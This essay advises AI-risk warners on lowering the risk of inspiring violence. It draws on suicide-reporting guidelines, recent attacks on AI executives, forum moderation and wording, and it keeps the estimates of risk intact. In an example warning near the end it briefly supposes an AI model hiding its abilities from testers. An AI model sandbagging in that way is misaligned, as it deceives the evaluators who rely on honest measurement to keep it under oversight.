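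Reporting an explicit threat against a named person is easy to defend and close to what the California Supreme Court asked of therapists in the Tarasoff case. But companies have an incentive to go further. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told *The San Francisco Standard* that AI companies face serious liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. As they become more hated, he said, "there's more pressure on them to over-disclose", even though they know some of the people they report are harmless. Justice Clark had a similar fear about nervous therapists.

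None of these reports shows Anthropic treating a high estimate of catastrophe as a threat, and it would be strange for the company to do so, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns about the dangers of AI himself. In August he rejected the idea that such warnings are the main reason the public dislikes AI. He blamed "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, which secretive monitoring of activists is unlikely to ease.

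The larger danger is that security staff accept the bad argument that anyone who expects extinction must favour violence. They would then have a reason to open a file on everyone who publishes a high estimate, including some of their own colleagues. According to Tech Times UK, the advertised job involves "behaviour-based" threat assessments, which is the right principle if the company keeps to it. A security team should worry about someone who buys a rifle and names a target, not someone who publishes an estimate of 50 per cent. A company that wants honest estimates from its critics and employees should publish that distinction, because people who are unsure whether a high estimate will make them suspects may say 10 per cent when they believe 50.

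## Ways of warning that lower the harm and keep the estimate

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50 per cent can't honestly say it is 10 per cent, but they can choose what to say alongside the number, where to publish it and how to describe the people who build AI. Nobody has tested whether these choices prevent violence by people frightened of AI. Journalists have faced a similar problem for much longer, because a report of a suicide may be true and important and still lead some readers to take their own lives.

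### Reporting on suicide

In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips found that US suicides rose in 26 of the 33 months when a suicide was front-page news. More than a hundred studies have followed. According to the World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), a guide for journalists, suicide rates rise by an average of 13 per cent in the month or two after sensational coverage of a celebrity's suicide. Researchers call this the Werther effect, after the hero of a Goethe novel.

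The guide advises journalists to leave out the method, the place and the contents of any note, to keep the story off the front page, and not to blame the death on a single cause. It also advises them to tell readers where to find help, preferably at the start of the story, and to list only a few services, because a long list can overwhelm people. The guide doesn't tell journalists to understate the problem. For example, it recommends "increasing suicide rates" over "suicide epidemic", which changes the tone but not the figures.

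The best-known evidence that such advice works comes from Vienna, where suicides on the underground railway rose from 1984. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention gave newspapers guidelines and persuaded them to report these deaths less often and less dramatically. Suicides and attempts fell from 19 in the first half of that year to 3 in the second, and the numbers stayed low for years. But when guidelines are introduced at a peak, a later fall might have happened without them. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a review of the research, cautions that the Vienna studies can't confirm what caused the fall.

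*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines appeared, journalists were about a third more likely to leave out the suicide method and 56 per cent more likely to include accurate facts about suicide and its prevention. Advice against sensational language made no clear difference. Suicides fell by an estimated 3 per cent, but only three studies measured them, and the true effect could range from a 16 per cent fall to an 11 per cent rise.

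Many journalists also don't follow the advice. Utterson, Daoud and Dutta (2017), in *Online media reporting of suicides*, checked 229 British online articles from one month and found that 199 broke at least one guideline. Among the most common faults was failing to mention any source of help.

Some reports seem to save lives. In randomised trials, stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable readers. The rapper Logic released a song whose title was the phone number of a US crisis line. During the 34 days when the song drew the most attention, the line received over 9,000 more calls than expected, and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected.

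Not reporting suicides at all may also help. The literature review *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* describes a study of a 286-day newspaper blackout in Detroit, during which suicide rates fell among young women. The guidelines still recommend careful reporting rather than a blackout, because the public has a right to know.

In a warning about AI, the estimate of the risk is like the fact of the death in a news story about a suicide. It is the news, and readers lose something important without it. An executive's home address is more like the method, since it doesn't help readers understand the danger but could help an attacker. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can count the suicides that follow a news story, but attacks over AI are too rare for a similar study.

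The guidelines apply most directly to reports of attacks. GNET (2026) warned that the attack on Altman could inspire copycats. The World Health Organization mentions advice to give mass killers less attention so that others don't identify with them, though the evidence of imitation is weaker for mass killings than for suicide. Two days after the attack, *The San Francisco Standard* reported a second incident at Altman's home and printed his address with a picture of the house. Although OpenAI later said that the second incident had nothing to do with Altman, a future one might target him.

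### The number, its grounds and something to do

A range and a list of reasons make an estimate easier to check and may also make it safer. Ball thinks the certainty of arguments about extinction makes them prone to stirring up violence. Someone who reads "we will all die" may conclude that nothing lawful can help. An estimate of 40 per cent without strict controls and 5 per cent with them is just as alarming about a future without controls, but it gives the reader a reason to want them. A warner can give such a pair of figures only if they are her real estimates, and if she thinks controls would barely help, she has to say so.

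Including the reasons and range for an estimate makes a warning longer, and a journalist may cut them. They also won't, and shouldn't, make a 95 per cent estimate sound moderate.

A frightened reader also needs something lawful to do. Research on fear appeals suggests that a warning works better when people believe the remedy will work, and people seem more inclined to support violence when they feel that nobody in power is listening. Someone giving a warning can name a vote, a court case, a public consultation or a campaign for a treaty. One or two are enough, for the same reason that journalists should list only a few crisis services.

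In November 2026, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks a court order under a California law against unfair business practices. The groups quote the companies' own warnings as evidence, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

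In their complaint, the plaintiffs write that "Defendants must be stopped." On a placard outside an executive's house, those words could sound like a call to attack, but here the plaintiffs are asking a judge to act. The case may fail, and a warner who mentions it shouldn't promise otherwise. But it is hard to say that peaceful methods have run out while a court has yet to rule.

The lawsuit may also mean that the public hears less from the people who know most about the systems. If plaintiffs can use an executive's estimate against the company, its lawyers have a good reason to tell executives to stop giving estimates.

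### Describing the people who build AI

Ball's main complaint after the attack was about language. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) quotes him as saying that the rhetoric of people who want to pause or stop AI "is out of control and it has gotten worse with time". Mowshowitz, who thinks it likely that AI will kill everyone, believes that nearly all the prominent people who share this fear speak responsibly. But in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* he asks the few exceptions to stop using certain phrases, even if they think the phrases are accurate:

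- calling people "murderers" or "evil", and especially "mass murderers" or "child murderers"
- asking "what did you expect" after an attack
- saying that the AI companies "brought this on themselves"
- describing violence as the "inevitable result" of failing to stop the companies.

Mowshowitz also lists what people should remain free to say if they believe it. They can publish their p(doom), call the creation of minds more powerful than ours an existential threat, and say that if anyone builds such a mind, everyone will die. He distinguishes that last claim, which is about cause and effect, from calling everyone who tries to build such a mind a mass murderer.

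A list like this is easier to follow than a general request to be less inflammatory, because people are more likely to agree on whether an essay calls somebody a murderer than on whether it is sensational.

Mowshowitz also reports that the writer Andy Masley called for caution when describing particular people and compared this to how people talk about abortion. The parallel is a good one because people who bombed abortion clinics justified it as preventing murder, as the LessWrong essay *You can't trust violence* notes. Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone can say so without naming an engineer, just as someone can say that abortion kills children without naming a doctor.

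According to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots*, Moreno-Gama called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" in a Substack post and told readers that "these people are almost nothing like you". We don't know whether he took this language from campaigners, but presenting executives as a different kind of person may make it easier to hurt them.

Before the attack, Critch had raised a broader worry in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*. He argues that repeatedly calling two groups enemies makes them more likely to become or remain enemies, and that enemies are more likely to end up in a catastrophic conflict. In his view, the harm grows with how widely and forcefully someone makes such remarks. Telling an unconnected colleague that two leaders "basically hate each other" does little harm, but telling one of the leaders, in a prominent social media post, that the other wants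 to destroy him does much more. Even someone who is sure that the hatred exists can decide "how much, how often, and where to bring it up".

Critch's public example was a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues supports Critch's concern, since greater enmity between the teams leads the leading team to take fewer safety precautions. Critch admits that it is hard to judge how much any one statement contributes.

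Several readers objected that his advice would distort the truth. One pointed out that officials plan on the assumption that the heads of AI companies can cooperate. If Altman and Amodei dislike each other as much as this reader believes, officials need to know. That is a good reason to disclose a hostile relationship that affects policy, but a much weaker reason to insult anyone, because officials can learn that two executives won't cooperate without hearing that either is evil.

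Campaigners can direct moral shame at what a person does. Some would say they need shame because calling the work dangerous isn't enough to make people leave an industry, and they may be right. Telling an engineer "You are training a system that you admit you can't control" gives her something to answer or to stop doing, while "You are evil" does not and may convince her colleagues that her critics aren't worth talking to. When one of Critch's readers compared AI developers to murderers, another suggested that "mass manslaughterer" would be more accurate, since developers don't intend to kill. That term is still harsh, but it describes what the speaker believes.

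Making warnings more polite may not do much to prevent violence. The AI Daily Brief cites a 2023 review by Rachel Kleinfeld of the Carnegie Endowment, which found that laboratory exercises could make political opponents feel warmer towards each other without changing their attitudes to violence. Dropping the word "murderer" may still help, because the word can seem to justify violence as well as cause ill feeling, but nobody has tested this.

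### Condemning violence convincingly

Ball took pause advocates' condemnations of violence to be mere disclaimers, and another critic objected that the advocates mostly said violence wouldn't work. Mowshowitz thinks the second objection sets an impossible standard, but he also says that a condemnation doesn't excuse the speaker unless everyone can see that the speaker means it.

A disclaimer probably changes little if the rest of the article contradicts it. If a campaigner calls an executive a child murderer for nine paragraphs and opposes violence in the tenth, readers may reasonably wonder which part to believe. The remedy is to rewrite the first nine paragraphs and keep the disclaimer.

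A condemnation of violence should also say which acts it rules out. Stop AI counts damage to property as violence, while PauseAI rejects all illegal activity. A supporter who hears only "we are nonviolent" might think burning an empty office is acceptable.

A warner who discourages violence can say first that attacking people is wrong, then that it would set back the cause, and then what to do instead. Jeff Ladish, an AI safety researcher, did something close to this in April when he asked people not to hurt anyone to slow AI down and added, "There are actual ways to help." Starting with the case for violence in order to refute it is probably unwise. The World Health Organization reports that when journalists list myths about suicide beside the facts, readers tend to remember the myths.

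PauseAI also argued in its statement that the attack showed why people need a peaceful movement to join. Mowshowitz thought this kind of talk risked inflaming the situation for little gain. The argument may well be correct, but a group that makes it on the day of an attack can look as if it is using the attack to recruit.

No study has measured whether such statements restrain anyone. They are unlikely to stop a person in acute psychosis, but they may matter more to that person's friends, who have to decide whether a remark about burning down a house is a joke or a reason to call for help.

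### Forums and threats

Campaign groups have more influence over their own forums than over distant readers. Elmore told Goldman that her group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging. A public Discord server is harder to control, because anyone can join. Moreno-Gama used PauseAI's server under the name "Butlerian Jihadist". Plenty of harmless science fiction fans might choose that name, since it refers to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

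PauseAI says its moderators warned him about the one message they found ambiguous, and banned him only after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as the group usually does with banned users, but stopped when colleagues realised investigators might need them. Other groups can avoid this mistake by saving a user's messages before removing them from view.

Stop AI's ban on discussing violence kept such talk off its forum, but it doesn't seem to have changed Moreno-Gama's mind. Someone who asks about such a rule, as he did, may be testing it, or may be thinking about violence and looking for others who are too. A moderator could privately ask the person why they want to know, and tell the police if the answer contains a threat. Volunteers aren't psychiatrists and will sometimes misjudge people, so a group should decide in advance who chooses whether to report someone.

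Stop AI had a clearer case in November 2025, when its members feared that a cofounder might get a weapon and attack employees of AI companies. The group says it expelled him, told the police and warned the companies' security staff. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) cites the calls to the police as evidence of how dangerous talk of doom has become. The calls are also evidence that a campaign group can act against one of its own members, whereas an isolated believer has no group around him to step in.

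PauseAI similarly says that without organised, peaceful movements there would still be desperate individuals, but nobody would be urging them to show restraint. This fits the research on people who feel ignored, though a group can also feed its members' fear. Moderators who banned every anxious person would lose the chance to calm them. According to AlterNet, researchers warn that mass surveillance of peaceful protesters, or silencing reasonable calls for regulation, could also push more people towards violence.

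### Choosing the audience and the moment

The same estimate can do more good and less harm when the audience can act on it. A legislator can propose a law, and a safety engineer can look for flaws. A class of fourteen-year-olds can do very little, so a speaker at a school should spend more time on what adults are doing about the danger, without lowering the estimate.

The harm also depends on where and how often people warn. A protest outside a company's office puts pressure on the company, while one outside an executive's home also frightens the children inside and reveals where the family lives. Under the suicide-reporting guidelines, journalists should avoid repeating a story unnecessarily, because the increase in deaths grows with the amount of coverage. A warner whose estimate hasn't changed can likewise wait for a new result or a vote before publishing it again.

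But people can't demand action on a danger they rarely hear about, so a warner should still publish the estimate where anyone can find it, and give every audience the same figure.

### Does calm wording mislead?

Abrams, a researcher on extremism at George Washington University, wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but avoid "doomerism". She says the story people tell about AI must rest on "facts and not fear". Most of this advice is for executives. Abrams thinks those who use apocalyptic language should back it by developing AI carefully, but that competition keeps them from doing so.

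Newton took the opposite view in Platformer. He struggled to see what it would mean to "de-escalate the rhetoric" when the companies expect powerful AI within a few years and the public is appalled. One of Critch's readers went further and argued that if you can't call people who may kill everyone your enemies, nobody will believe you are as worried as you say.

This has some merit, because readers judge a warning partly by its tone. If a neighbour mentions between remarks about the weather that your roof is on fire, you may think she is joking. A warner who expects a disaster but writes without emotion could mislead readers in the same way. If "doomerism" includes saying that AI will probably kill everyone, Abrams's advice would also require people who sincerely believe this to hide their view.

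A calm warning can still convey grave danger. A surgeon can say "without this operation you will probably die within a year" in a level voice, and the patient will understand how serious it is. A warner can also describe her own fear without calling anyone an enemy. She can show readers how seriously she takes the danger by writing, "This frightens me, and it has changed how I plan my life." If she believes that everyone will probably die, she should say so in those words, but the health experiments give her little reason to look for more terrifying ones.

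### One warning in two versions

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 30 per cent and is worried about an invented company, Corvane AI, and its invented chief executive, Martin Hale. She could write:

Suppose a warning gives a 30 per cent chance that AI will have killed nearly everyone by 2050. It then calls Martin Hale of Corvane AI a mass murderer for going ahead despite knowing the risk, tells readers that writing to politicians is a waste of time, and says Hale will be to blame when somebody attacks him. The writer can lower the harm by keeping the estimate and removing the accusation of murder, the claim that political action is useless, and the excuse for violence.

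Or she could write:

> I think there is a 30 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will have killed nearly everyone. It could be as low as 10 per cent or as high as 50, and some experts would give figures outside that range. My main reason is that companies are trying to build systems that can outthink us, and nobody knows how to make sure such systems do what we want. I would lower my estimate if independent testers could reliably catch a model that was hiding its abilities. Corvane AI plans to train its next model before finishing the safety tests it promised in March. That is reckless, and its board should stop it. On 12 May the state senate will vote on a bill to make those tests compulsory. The bill may fail, but the vote will be close, so I'm asking you to call your senator. The risk frightens me, and it may frighten you, but threatening or hurting anyone because of it would be wrong even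 if it worked, and it wouldn't work.

| Change in the second version | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a range, a reason and a result that would lower the estimate | Readers can check the claim and see that the outcome isn't certain | Takes longer to read |
| Calls a decision "reckless" instead of calling Hale a "mass murderer" | Criticises what the company did and doesn't suggest that Hale has lost his right to safety | May make readers less angry and less likely to share it |
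| Names a vote instead of saying that politicians won't listen | Gives frightened people something lawful to do | Goes out of date, and the bill may fail |
| Rejects violence instead of excusing it in advance | Leaves an attacker no approval to point to | Some readers will dismiss it as a disclaimer |

The words "I think" don't soften the estimate, because the number is the same and was always a judgement. The second version leaves out the claim that politicians won't listen. If the researcher has evidence that a senator refuses to meet anyone but Corvane's lobbyists, she should publish it, since voters can use it.

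A newspaper may still print only the first sentence, so the researcher can put the estimate and the remedy in that sentence: "I think there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will kill nearly everyone by 2050, and on 12 May the senate will vote on a bill that could make this less likely."
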